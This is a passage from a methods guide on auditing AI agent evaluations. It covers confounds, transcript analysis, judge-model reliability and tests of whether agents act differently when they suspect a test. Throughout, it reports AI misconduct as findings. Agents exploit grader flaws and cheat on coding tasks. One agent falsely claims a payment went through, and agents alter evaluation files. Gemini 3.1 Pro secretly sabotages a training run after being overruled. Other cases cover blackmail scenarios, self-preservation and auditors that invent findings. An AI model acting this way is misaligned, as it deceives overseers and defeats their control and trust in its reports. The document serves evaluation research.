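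One of their cases would have passed every dummy-agent test. A benchmark of program speed used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed part, so a program could store its results during the warm-up and look them up during the timed part. An agent that did nothing would still fail and a correct solution would still pass, as they should. Someone has to read what an agent did to find this kind of fault. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, the agent, the harness or the grader changes.

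### The dry run and the record of settings

For the dry run, a capable agent attempts a few tasks, and the evaluator reads everything. This can also serve as the trial run for blinding, but the evaluator also checks the final answers and the grader's messages. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

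Researchers found a grading flaw in CVE-Bench after trial agents kept passing one type of attack. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether something had contacted it. The server was on the agent's own network, so the agent could contact it directly without going through the application. After the researchers closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

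Dry runs can miss rare faults. Ten runs have about an 11% chance of missing a fault that affects one run in five, and about a 60% chance of missing one that affects one run in 20. The evaluator should keep dry runs out of the final results, because the setup may have changed after them.

Once the setup is final, the harness should save the following with every run:

- the exact model version, the provider and the date;
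- the versions of the scaffold, tasks, container and grader;
- the full prompt, the time and token limits, and the network rules;
- the random seeds, where the software allows them;
- every tool call and its result, the final state, and the grader's output.

Chen could not have repeated the 4,320 runs, because the benchmark had no way to fix the random seed and the provider did not offer permanent model versions. The saved tool calls made it possible to correct the scores without new runs. All 33,402 replayed tool results matched the originals character for character, which is good evidence that the corrected scores are right.

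Random seeds matter even when two runs seem to end in the same state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two end states in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, that had matched in a database comparison. The same request then produced different results in the two because their random-number generators were in different states, which the comparison had not checked.

### What to write down before the first real run

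The evaluator should now write down the claim the results are supposed to support, including its limits. An example is "With this scaffold and a million tokens per task, the model can repair at least half of these 60 bugs without seeing the published fixes." Under this wording, a run in which the agent read a published fix can't count in favour of the claim, and one that ran out of tokens counts against it.

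The exclusion rules specify which faults make a run unusable and how much evidence is needed to establish a fault. They should apply to passes and failures alike. They also have to cover crashes, since Wang and colleagues warn against silently leaving failed or crashed tasks out of the total.

The rerun rule specifies which faults justify another attempt, how many attempts are allowed, and which result counts. Without one, an evaluator may rerun failures that look odd and leave odd-looking passes alone. If an agent passes 40% of the time, and the evaluator reruns half of the failures and keeps the new results, the expected score rises to 52% with no change in the agent. A rule such as "rerun once if the provider's log shows an error that three retries did not fix" avoids this because it depends on the log and applies whether the run passed or failed.

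Plans will still change. Chen registered the design and a stopping rule in advance, then dropped one agent because it never showed the behaviour under study in 120 pilot runs. For another part of the study, Chen planned to use 200 runs of a certain kind, but the archive contained only 106, so Chen used them all. Both changes are in a numbered log published with the data, where readers can see the original plan and why it changed.

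## Reading transcripts for signs of a confound

Checks before the real runs catch only the faults that the evaluator thought to test for. The evaluator has to look for the rest in the runs themselves, because very different runs can earn the same score. In one task, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy and a specialist astronomy model that they could run. The agents averaged 68.5%, although their own underlying model scored about 97% when it answered the questions directly. In 99.8% of runs, the agent had used the specialist model, which scores only 67%, and had apparently relied on its answers. A reader who saw only the 68.5% could mistake this reliance for a lack of astronomical knowledge. It was a finding for Wiedmann and colleagues, who wanted to know whether agents would turn down a weak tool, but it would have been a confound in a test of what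 the agents knew about astronomy.

Kirgis and colleagues call the systematic study of such records log analysis, and propose four principles for it:

1. Choose the validity question that the analysis has to answer.
2. Check that the record contains everything needed to answer it.
3. Write a rubric for labelling transcripts, and compare its labels with people's on transcripts that nobody used to write it.
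4. Relate the labels to the outcomes of the runs.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and elsewhere give a more detailed guide in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). They put more weight on reading transcripts by hand before automating anything, a step they say people are often tempted to skip.

### The question and the record

Which mistakes matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator checking whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases. False alarms do little harm because someone can check each one, but a missed case could be serious. If the evaluator instead wants to estimate how much some behaviour changes the pass rate, both false alarms and missed cases matter because either can bias the estimate.

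Some questions are about external validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo score about the same on the airline tasks of τ-bench. But Kirgis and colleagues found that, in 13 tasks where the simulated customer presses for something the airline's policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company choosing between the two models would want to know about this difference, which the scores don't show.

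A complete record includes the full instructions, every tool result and error message, the final answer, and what the grader received and decided. Error messages are easy to leave out. Dubois and colleagues mention that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages gave the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later, and a record of only the agent's own messages would not have shown it.

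The record should also include runs that stopped early. Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs before the analysis in their worked example. That may be reasonable in a study of refusals, but an evaluator looking for faults in the setup should keep these runs, because a crash may be one of those faults.

An agent's own account can't replace the tool record. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes in which an agent had to book a flight. The agent clicked the payment button, did not look at the page that followed, and wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment, although the browser was still on the payment page. It then put the flights in a real calendar and told the user the booking was complete.

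The simulated user also needs checking. In another run of the same task, the agent said it could not find the reservation details, and the model playing the user invented a confirmation number, flight times and a price. The agent then relied on those details. Someone who read only the agent's messages could have blamed the agent for all the errors that followed.

Agents have altered evaluation files that they could reach, so the harness should keep its logs outside the environment.

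### Where to look first

Some patterns in the scores make a fault more likely, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every agent fails a task | Wrong answer key, missing file, broken tool | The task is hard |
| Stronger models do worse than weaker ones | The grader penalises correct work | Chance, or stronger models refuse more often |
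| A score jumps suddenly | Leaked answer, changed grader | A better model, or chance |
| A run succeeds in very few steps | Shortcut, or a grader that accepts empty work | The task is easy |
| A model solves hard tasks and fails easy ones | Leaks in the hard tasks, faults in the easy ones | The difficulty ratings are wrong |
| A run ends close to its limit | Broken tool that the agent keeps retrying | The task takes that long |

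A task on which stronger models do worse is especially suspicious if the agent has to follow written rules. If the answer key requires something the rules forbid, a careless agent may pass where a careful one fails.

Before looking for the cause of a jump in score, the evaluator should check whether chance could explain it. On a benchmark of 50 tasks with one attempt at each, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two such scores can easily differ by 15 points when nothing has changed. With 500 tasks, a difference of more than about 6 points would be unusual. Repeating the runs is a better check than either figure, because agents vary so much from run to run. Comparing the jump with results on other benchmarks also helps, and is how Poolside's team came to suspect its SWE-Bench Pro score.

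Transcripts chosen because they look suspicious are good for finding faults but can't be used to estimate how common those faults are. If 10 of the 20 shortest successes turn out to be shortcuts, the share among all successes is probably much lower than half. An estimate needs a random sample, and Dubois and colleagues suggest reading both suspicious and randomly chosen transcripts.

### Writing the rubric and checking it

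A rubric is a written procedure for deciding which label a transcript gets. The first version is rarely good enough, as Dubois and colleagues found when they looked for refusals in runs of Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles described earlier. They first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. They then had a judge model sort whole transcripts into four groups, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. When they checked the labels, they found that some models had given up after claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable or the container was faulty, so they added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal.

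That addition makes sense if the container works. If the container is broken, the agent has correctly reported a confound, but the judge will label the report a refusal. The judge therefore needs facts about the setup that the transcript may not contain. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their judge the intended solution, the agent's final files, and automatically collected facts about scoring and about which models the agent had used.

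Narrow factual questions seem to help. Baek and colleagues asked whether an email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". People checked a 10% sample of the transcripts and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

These figures are a little less impressive than they look. Agents met most of the criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would also have agreed with people most of the time. Each run also has many criteria, so a small error rate per criterion can affect a larger share of runs. In Singapore's runs, the judge and the people disagreed on three of 408 criteria but agreed on every criterion in only 91.7% of runs, as one would expect if the disagreements fell in three different runs out of 36.

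The rubric also needs a label for runs in which the behaviour never had a chance to occur. In one of Korea's scenarios, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing secrets contained in them, but it read only the titles. The judge marked the secrets as safely handled and described the failure to open the issues as a protective measure, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable. In Korea's runs, up to 19.1% of one model's safety criteria were not applicable, so counting them as safe would have overstated the model's safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) compared two judge models with human annotators, but the judges had no "not applicable" label. The organisers left these cases out when they calculated how often judges and people disagreed, so the rate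 doesn't show how the judges handled them.

People who check the labels should not see the judge's verdicts first, since they may be inclined to agree with them. In the joint exercise, the annotators could refer to the verdicts, which may have made the judges look more accurate than they were.

The final check should also use new transcripts. Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal judge chose the correct label out of four in 99.0% of cases on a validation set of 400. But they revised a definition after looking at the results, then tested the new version on the same set. The second test is useful for debugging, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge would do on new transcripts.

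### Relating labels to outcomes

Once the labels are reliable, Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often each one occurs in passing and failing runs. If agents cheated only in runs that failed anyway, the cheating did not inflate the score. If a label meant to identify a cause of failure is more common in passing runs, the rubric may be wrong.

The next step is to calculate a risk ratio, which is the pass rate of runs with the label divided by the pass rate of runs without it. Suppose 40 of 200 runs contain a "command not found" error. Eight of those 40 pass (20%), compared with 80 of the other 160 (50%), so the risk ratio is 0.4. The missing command did not necessarily cause this difference.

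But the same ratio can appear when the error has no effect. Suppose agents pass 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with or without the error. If 32 of the 40 runs with the error are on hard tasks, and only 32 of the other 160 are, the expected pass rates are again 20% with the error and 50% without it. Comparing runs on the same task removes this problem, and with enough data a regression can do something similar for many tasks and models at once. Kirgis and colleagues still advise against causal claims without an experiment, because the runs may differ in ways that nobody labelled.

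### The τ-Bench Airline review

Kirgis and colleagues tried out their procedure on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with runs from 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked whether the benchmark was understating what the agents could do. The score in question is the share of tasks that an agent passes in all five of five attempts. For $T$ tasks, with $c_i$ successes in $n_i$ attempts at task $i$, they estimate it as

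$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{5}\Big/\binom{n_i}{5}.$$

This is a strict measure. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will pass all five only 59% of the time.

The researchers first wrote the rubric using tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. Two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the transcripts along with the airline's policy and the answer key. They were to blame the benchmark only if the agent had followed the written policy, had acted on a reasonable reading of what the customer wanted, and had still failed because of a wrong answer key, wrong data or an ambiguous request. If the agent had clearly broken the policy, they were to stop there. Finally, the researchers checked every task themselves.

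This is how they found the 25 faulty tasks mentioned earlier. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, and several of these required the agent to cancel a booking it wasn't allowed to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions. In one of these, the simulated customer strayed from the task and booked a new flight, and in another it confused the direction of travel. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a passenger's name that didn't match between records and an upgrade tool that changed a ticket's price without changing the cabin.

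Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The higher score covers only the 25 remaining tasks, so it doesn't mean that the agents are twice as capable as people thought. Kirgis and colleagues did not repair the removed tasks and run them again, so we don't know how the agents would have done on corrected versions.

The review also applied its rubric only to failed runs, so it would not have revealed tasks that are too easy to pass. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, so some of the passes behind the 40.0% may be undeserved. A second rubric for passing runs would have helped to find them.

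### How many transcripts to read

If a share $p$ of runs is affected by some fault, the chance that a random sample of $n$ transcripts contains at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the evaluator has to read

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

transcripts, or roughly $3/p$. The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column is about judges, which come next.

| Share of runs affected | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Share of a good judge's flags that are correct |
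|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 67% |
| 5% | 59 | 49% |
| 1% | 299 | 15% |
| 0.3% | 998 | 5% |

The 0.3% rate in the bottom row matches the rate of successful cheating that CAISI found in its Cybench logs. An evaluator who reads 50 random transcripts and sees nothing wrong can't rule out a fault that affects one run in 20.

These numbers assume that the reader recognises every case. If the reader notices only half of them, the number of transcripts needed at a 1% rate rises from 299 to 598. These samples are also only large enough to find a case, and measuring the rate takes many more transcripts. Three cases in 299 transcripts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%.

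A random sample of runs is inefficient when the fault is in the task, because every run of that task will probably show it. If an evaluator draws 50 runs at random from a large archive spread evenly over 50 tasks, the sample will cover only about 32 tasks. Reading one run of each task takes the same effort and covers all 50. For intermittent faults, such as a provider's server errors, spreading the sample over dates and providers works better.

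### When most of a judge's flags are wrong

Few people will read 998 transcripts, so evaluators usually have a judge model read them all and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose that the judge flags 90% of affected runs (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of unaffected ones (its specificity). If 1% of 10,000 runs are affected, there are 100 real cases, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. In general, with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of correct flags is

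$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

The judge is still useful here, because a person who reads the 585 flagged transcripts will see 90 of the 100 real cases with about 6% of the work of reading everything. But reporting the flags without reading those transcripts would put the rate at 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can in principle correct the flag rate for them, but when the fault is rare, the result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. With a specificity of 95%, a flag rate of 5.85% implies that 1% of runs are affected. If the specificity is really 94%, the same calculation gives a rate below zero. Distinguishing 94% from 95% would take thousands of hand-labelled transcripts.

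The usual way to validate a judge can hide the problem. Kirgis and colleagues suggest having people check a balanced set of transcripts, with a similar number from each class. This is sensible because a random set might contain almost no real cases. But if half the transcripts in the set are affected, 95% of this judge's flags would be correct. The evaluator should measure sensitivity and specificity on the balanced set, then use them to recalculate the share of correct flags at the rate of affected transcripts expected in the real runs.

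Missed cases are harder to find. Dubois and colleagues advise checking some of the runs the judge did not flag. In this example, the 9,415 unflagged transcripts contain 10 real cases, and a person would have to read about 2,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A smaller sample can show that a judge misses a large share of the cases of a common problem, but it is of very little use for rare ones.

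### Whether judges bring the problem back

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that an evaluator who didn't trust a score now has to trust the labels of another language model, which need their own evaluation, and so on. They reply that the judge has a much easier job than the agent, because it has to look for one kind of behaviour in a fixed text, while the agent has to act coherently over thousands of steps. They claim only that judges provide useful evidence at a reasonable cost, not that they are reliable enough to settle the matter.

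Their own results give this reply some support. Measured against the researchers' manual review of the 50 airline tasks, the judges did as follows:

| | Tasks flagged | Of these, faulty according to the manual review | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 (73%) | 96% |

The judges found nearly all of the faults but also reported a fair number of false ones. The last column may be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers had the judges' list when they checked manually and could more easily have overlooked a fault that neither judge had noticed.

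Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 of the tasks that Amazon's researchers had separately judged faulty, including four that Kirgis and colleagues had cleared. If a task counts as faulty when either group of researchers judged it so, 28 of Sonnet's 33 flags (85%) were correct. On this benchmark, Sonnet agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40 of the 50 tasks, almost as many as the 41 on which Amazon's researchers agreed with them.

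A second judge helps less than one might hope. Both judges flagged the same 29 tasks, but the manual review had cleared at least six of them. If two judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

In practice, the regress ends with a person reading the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the judge cite the messages that support its label, because judges sometimes report things that are not there. Someone can then check a flag in a few minutes without having to trust the judge. This catches false alarms but not missed cases. The objection has real force for missed cases, because the judge that Shao and colleagues used overlooked nine of 38 real problems. An evaluator can reasonably rely on a judge to find examples of a fault, but a judge finding no faults is weak evidence that a setup has none.

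Reading also costs money, especially if a strong model has to go through million-token transcripts several times while people refine the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues consider whether an evaluator on a fixed budget should buy more runs instead. They believe that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more, though they don't measure this. The better choice depends on the kind of error. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help when a task's answer key contradicts the airline's policy, because an agent that follows the policy will fail every time.

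## Testing whether a cue changed the result

Finding the word "vulnfactory" in a transcript shows that the cue was present, but not that the agent noticed it or that it changed what the agent did. These three claims need different evidence, and people often conflate them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) makes a related distinction between recognising an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it.

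### What a transcript can establish

A complete record of a run is enough to establish that the cue was present. If the agent mentions the cue in its reasoning, that is good evidence that it noticed the cue, but only suggestive evidence that the cue changed what it did, because the agent might have done the same thing without it.

An agent's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to what caused its behavior. *Why Did My Model Do That* investigates a model that blew the whistle on a company by email. The model gave many motives at once, so the researchers changed parts of the scenario to see which ones affected its behavior. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

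An agent may notice a cue without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for putting a model's internal activity into words and applies it to a test in which Claude could blackmail someone and chose not to. Even in runs where Claude voiced no suspicion, the method produced descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These descriptions are a model's interpretation and could be wrong.

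A model's silence about a cue doesn't rule out an effect either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model that researchers had trained to add type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. The model sometimes added them without writing anything about a test, so its reasoning didn't show why its behaviour had changed.

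Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. The same paper points out that the answer doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the evaluation while working on the original prompt, because it may have worked it out only when asked.

### The paired rerun

To find out whether a cue had an effect, the evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without it. For Contrast Security, this would have meant many runs with "vulnfactory" in the path and many with "work", using the same model version, prompts and limits. Four precautions make the comparison fair:

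- The evaluator changes only the cue. If the new version also has a tidier codebase or a shorter prompt, either could explain the difference.
- A random draw decides the order of the runs. If all the runs with the cue come first, a change at the model's provider halfway through could look like an effect of the cue.
- Along with the exclusion rules, the evaluator fixes beforehand which behaviour counts, how many runs there will be and how to calculate the difference.
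- Whoever labels the transcripts doesn't know which version they are reading. This may mean replacing the path in a copy of each transcript, because a judge model can react to the cue too.

Suppose the behaviour of interest is leaving a critical flaw unrepaired, and it occurs in 18 of 40 runs with the cue (45%) and 6 of 40 without it (15%). The difference is 30 percentage points. With $p_1$ and $p_0$ as the two rates and $n$ runs of each version, an approximate 95% interval is

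$$(p_1-p_0)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

The estimated effect is 30 points, with an interval of about 11 to 49. The cue very probably increased the behaviour, but the effect could be modest or very large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

The formula treats all 80 runs as independent. If they come from eight tasks, with five runs of each version per task, the evaluator should also calculate the difference within each task and check how much it varies between tasks. An effect that comes entirely from two of the eight tasks gives little evidence about the others.

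With 10 runs of each version, a similar result would be 5 against 2. The difference is still 30 points, but the interval now runs from about −10 to 70, so the cue could have had no effect. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, 5 against 0 would be significant at the usual 5% level, but 4 against 0 would not. If the true rates were 45% and 15%, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only about 14% of the time, compared with about 80% for 40 runs of each version. Ten runs are enough for very large effects, such as a rise from 10% to 80%, which would give a significant result in about five experiments out of six.

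A third version can help explain an effect. If agents also leave more flaws unrepaired when the folder has an odd but irrelevant name, the strangeness of the name may matter more than its meaning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses this kind of control in a study of chat prompts. One version adds a note that the model is in a safety evaluation. Another adds only a note that the service logs the model's responses to improve quality. Comparing the two separates the effect of a test from the effect of monitoring.

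### Why sorting runs by suspicion isn't enough

Comparing runs in which the agent voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not is no substitute for the rerun. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. In its simulated scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, for example by zeroing out the data that specified what to remove.

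Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). By the formula above, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −36 to +53 points, though the formula is only approximate for samples this small. The data are compatible with suspicion greatly increasing sabotage, greatly reducing it, or making no difference.

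Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because suspicion was not randomly assigned. The simulated company may have been less convincing in some runs, and whatever made it less convincing could have affected both suspicion and sabotage. An agent could also start to suspect a test only after acting.

A comparison between models has the same weakness. Lynch and colleagues find it striking that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model that repeatedly sabotaged in secret, also voiced suspicion of a test most often. The other 11 models together intervened covertly once in 220 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from those models in many ways, and the researchers developed the scenario partly by trying versions on it. They say they can't rule out that recognising the test caused both the sabotage and the voiced suspicion.

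The paired rerun measures the average effect of including the cue, whether or not the agent notices it. To estimate the effect of noticing the cue, the evaluator has to assume that it affects only agents that notice it. Under that assumption, if agents notice the cue in 60% of the runs that contain it and never suspect anything without it, an average effect of 30 points implies an effect of 50 points in the runs where they noticed. If the evaluator counts only the agents that say they noticed, the 60% is probably too low, which would make the 50-point estimate too high.

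### What direct tests have found

Experiments that change a model's evidence or beliefs about being tested have found effects in some cases and not in others. The simplest method is to tell the model it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* gave four models identical requests in six languages and changed only the note before each request. Compared with a deployment version of the note, one announcing a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points and refusals of benign requests by 3.9 points. The models seem to have become more cautious in general as well as stricter about harm. The size of the effect may not carry over to agents, because this was a chat experiment and an open announcement is a much stronger cue than a folder name.

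Kissane and colleagues made coding audits more realistic by using real prompts, tools and codebases. These changes raised the audits' realism win rate but did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for frequent cheating, the cheating rate rose slightly, but the error bars were large.

This is evidence against a very large effect on Sonnet 4.5's cheating, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one. With 50 audits for each version of the auditor and a cheating rate near 50%, the confidence interval for the difference between two versions would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% confident about whether it is in a test, in which case a partial improvement in realism would have no effect. The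 new material also changed the coding environment, so even a clear difference in cheating might not have been due to the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) changed a model's internal activity instead of the environment. It uses a technique that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. The researchers then switched off these patterns and others associated with evaluation awareness.

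Stated awareness fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180 (7%). If the runs were independent, this rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the 95% interval for the new rate is about 4% to 12%. But the 180 runs came from only six versions of the prompt, so the result applies mainly to this scenario. The model still refused to blackmail anyone in the great majority of runs, often giving ethical reasons, so recognising the test accounted for some of its good behaviour but not most of it.

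The experiment would also have missed the effect with fewer runs. With 40 runs of each version, a rise from 0% to 7% would typically appear as three cases in one version and none in the other, which is not statistically significant.

As with the earlier suppression experiment, the change may have disturbed the model in other ways. A model that can no longer represent "fake" may become more gullible in general. Heidari and colleagues also found that one model, Qwen3-32B, returned empty responses at some settings when they shifted its activations along a direction linked to evaluation awareness.

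Researchers can check whether suppressing evaluation awareness changed a model's behaviour through general damage by making an equally strong change that has nothing to do with tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that reports such a control. Inhibiting one representation of evaluation awareness led to moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. However, inhibiting the other representations also had much smaller effects, so the result depends on which one the researchers choose. In Anthropic's earlier suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour rose only "in some cases", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

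*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models were hiding a preference for their own survival because they recognised the evaluation. Suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models where this was feasible, which is evidence against concealment in those two. The method wasn't feasible on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest rate of awareness-related language in the study (42.6%) and a low rate of self-preservation (12.7%). The researchers say they can't tell whether Haiku had little such preference or was concealing it.

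Jonnalagadda (2026), in a draft technical report, cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting or deleting sentences about being evaluated partway through the reasoning had limited effects on the behaviour of open-weight models. If that is right, deleting "this looks like a test" doesn't remove any effect the cue had, and a model that writes it isn't necessarily acting on it. Jonnalagadda therefore varied the prompt instead, in a study of 32,170 runs, and found that the prompt's framing was a more reliable guide to changes in refusals than whether the reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated.

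These experiments differ in their models, behaviours and methods, so averaging their results wouldn't give a general correction for evaluation awareness. But they make it reasonable to suspect that a test cue reduced bad behaviour in a scenario with an obvious moral temptation, such as the blackmail test. There is less evidence either way for ordinary coding tasks.

### When the test finds no effect

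A null result must be reported with its confidence interval. "No significant difference" could mean the effect lies between −3 and +4 percentage points or between −30 and +40. Only the narrower interval would justify saying the cue made little difference, and the evaluator should decide before the runs how large a difference would matter. Estimating a difference to within 5 points takes roughly 650 runs of each version when the behaviour occurs in about 30% of runs. Many evaluators can't do that many, so their null results will remain inconclusive.

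It is also worth checking whether removing a cue worked. If agents voice as much suspicion as before, they may be relying on another cue. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. The models' awareness depended on how plausible the task was, rather than how realistic the scenario was. Removing system prompt instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. An evaluator who had changed only the file names could have got a null result because the instructions were still there.

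A cue's effects can also cancel out in the average. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that how a model frames a suspected evaluation affects its behaviour, and that treating the prompt as a test of capabilities predicts compliance. If a cue makes an agent 20 percentage points more likely to comply on half the tasks and 20 points less likely on the other half, the average effect is zero. Comparing runs with and without the cue on each task would reveal these effects, provided there are enough runs per task.

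Running the method on a model trained to react to tests in a known way can show whether the method detects effects. For example, the model that adds type hints in evaluations should stop adding them when the cues are removed. If it doesn't, a null result on another model is weak evidence that the cues had no effect.

### When the evaluator can't run the test

Sometimes the cue can't be removed, because the task itself makes the model suspicious. Suppressing that suspicion inside the model requires access to its internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version since the original runs.

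The effect of the cue is then unknown and may not be zero. The evaluator should not adjust the score by a figure from another experiment, because even the direction of the effect varies. But the evaluator can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, for example from "the agent does not blackmail people" to "the agent did not attempt blackmail in 100 runs of a scenario that it often called a test."

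Comparing rates of stated awareness in the evaluation and in real use can help show how much doubt is appropriate. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that rates on its safety evaluations were consistent with those on deployment prompts, except in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). A match is only mildly reassuring, because unstated awareness could still differ. A much higher rate in the evaluation is a stronger reason for doubt, and it would be risky to assume that the model behaves the same way in deployment as it did in the jailbreak test.

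## Checking what an auditing agent says about the environment

Most evaluators don't have time to test every container and read every transcript, so they hand part of the work to an auditing agent, or auditor, which is an AI agent that investigates a model or a setup and reports what it finds. Some auditors inspect a setup, as BenchJack did when it searched benchmarks for flaws. Others read and label transcripts. Others, like the one in Petri, simulate the target's environment. In all three roles, the auditor gives the evaluator a fluent report that may be false.

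| Error | What it might look like | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating another agent's claim | An agent wrote that its container was broken, and the auditor reports this as a fact | Give the auditor the raw record and hold back other agents' conclusions |
| Trusting a stale file | The auditor reads "network: off" in an old configuration file | Test the setting itself |
| Claiming checks it never made | "I reviewed all 200 transcripts", after opening 120 | Count what it opened, using its tool log |
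| Inventing findings | The auditor quotes a line that isn't in the transcript | Search the source for every quotation |
| Contradicting its own simulation | The auditor lists a file, then tells the target that no such file exists | Store the simulated files and messages outside the auditor's memory |
| Choosing a verdict for its consequences | The auditor describes a refusal correctly, then labels it as compliance | Keep the use of the label out of the auditor's view |

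Researchers have measured some of these errors in auditors of other material, such as supply-chain reports and academic papers, and others in agents doing ordinary work. The error rates may therefore be different for auditors of agent evaluations, but the same kinds of error probably occur, since the models and much of the work are similar.

### Repeating another agent's claim

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested whether an auditor checks what other agents tell it. In a simulated supply chain, six agents each handled one step, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods at a shop. Each agent reported whether it had noticed a problem and, if so, at which step it thought the problem had begun. In half the episodes, Arslan planted a defect, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. A different model, a mid-sized Qwen, then acted as auditor.

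The auditor's instructions said that there might or might not be a defect, and that reporting none was a correct answer.

| Model running the six agents | Episode | Auditor claims a defect | Auditor names a responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Defect | 42.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No defect, but an agent raised a false alarm | 34.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defect | 40.4% | 40.4% |
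| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No defect, but an agent raised a false alarm | 74.7% | 62.6% |
| Both | No defect, and all agents silent | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bottom row covers 7,996 episodes, and the auditor made no allegation in any of them. It almost never started a false accusation, but it often endorsed one that an agent had already made. With the Claude agents, it claimed a defect more often after a false alarm than when there really was a defect. (The figures for real defects may include episodes in which no agent had reported anything, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

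The agents raised false alarms in about 10% of clean episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini and about 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Over all clean episodes, the auditor would therefore have named an innocent party in roughly 3.4% and 0.6% of cases. But evaluators usually call for an audit because somebody has reported a problem, so the auditor's higher error rates in episodes with a false alarm are the relevant ones.

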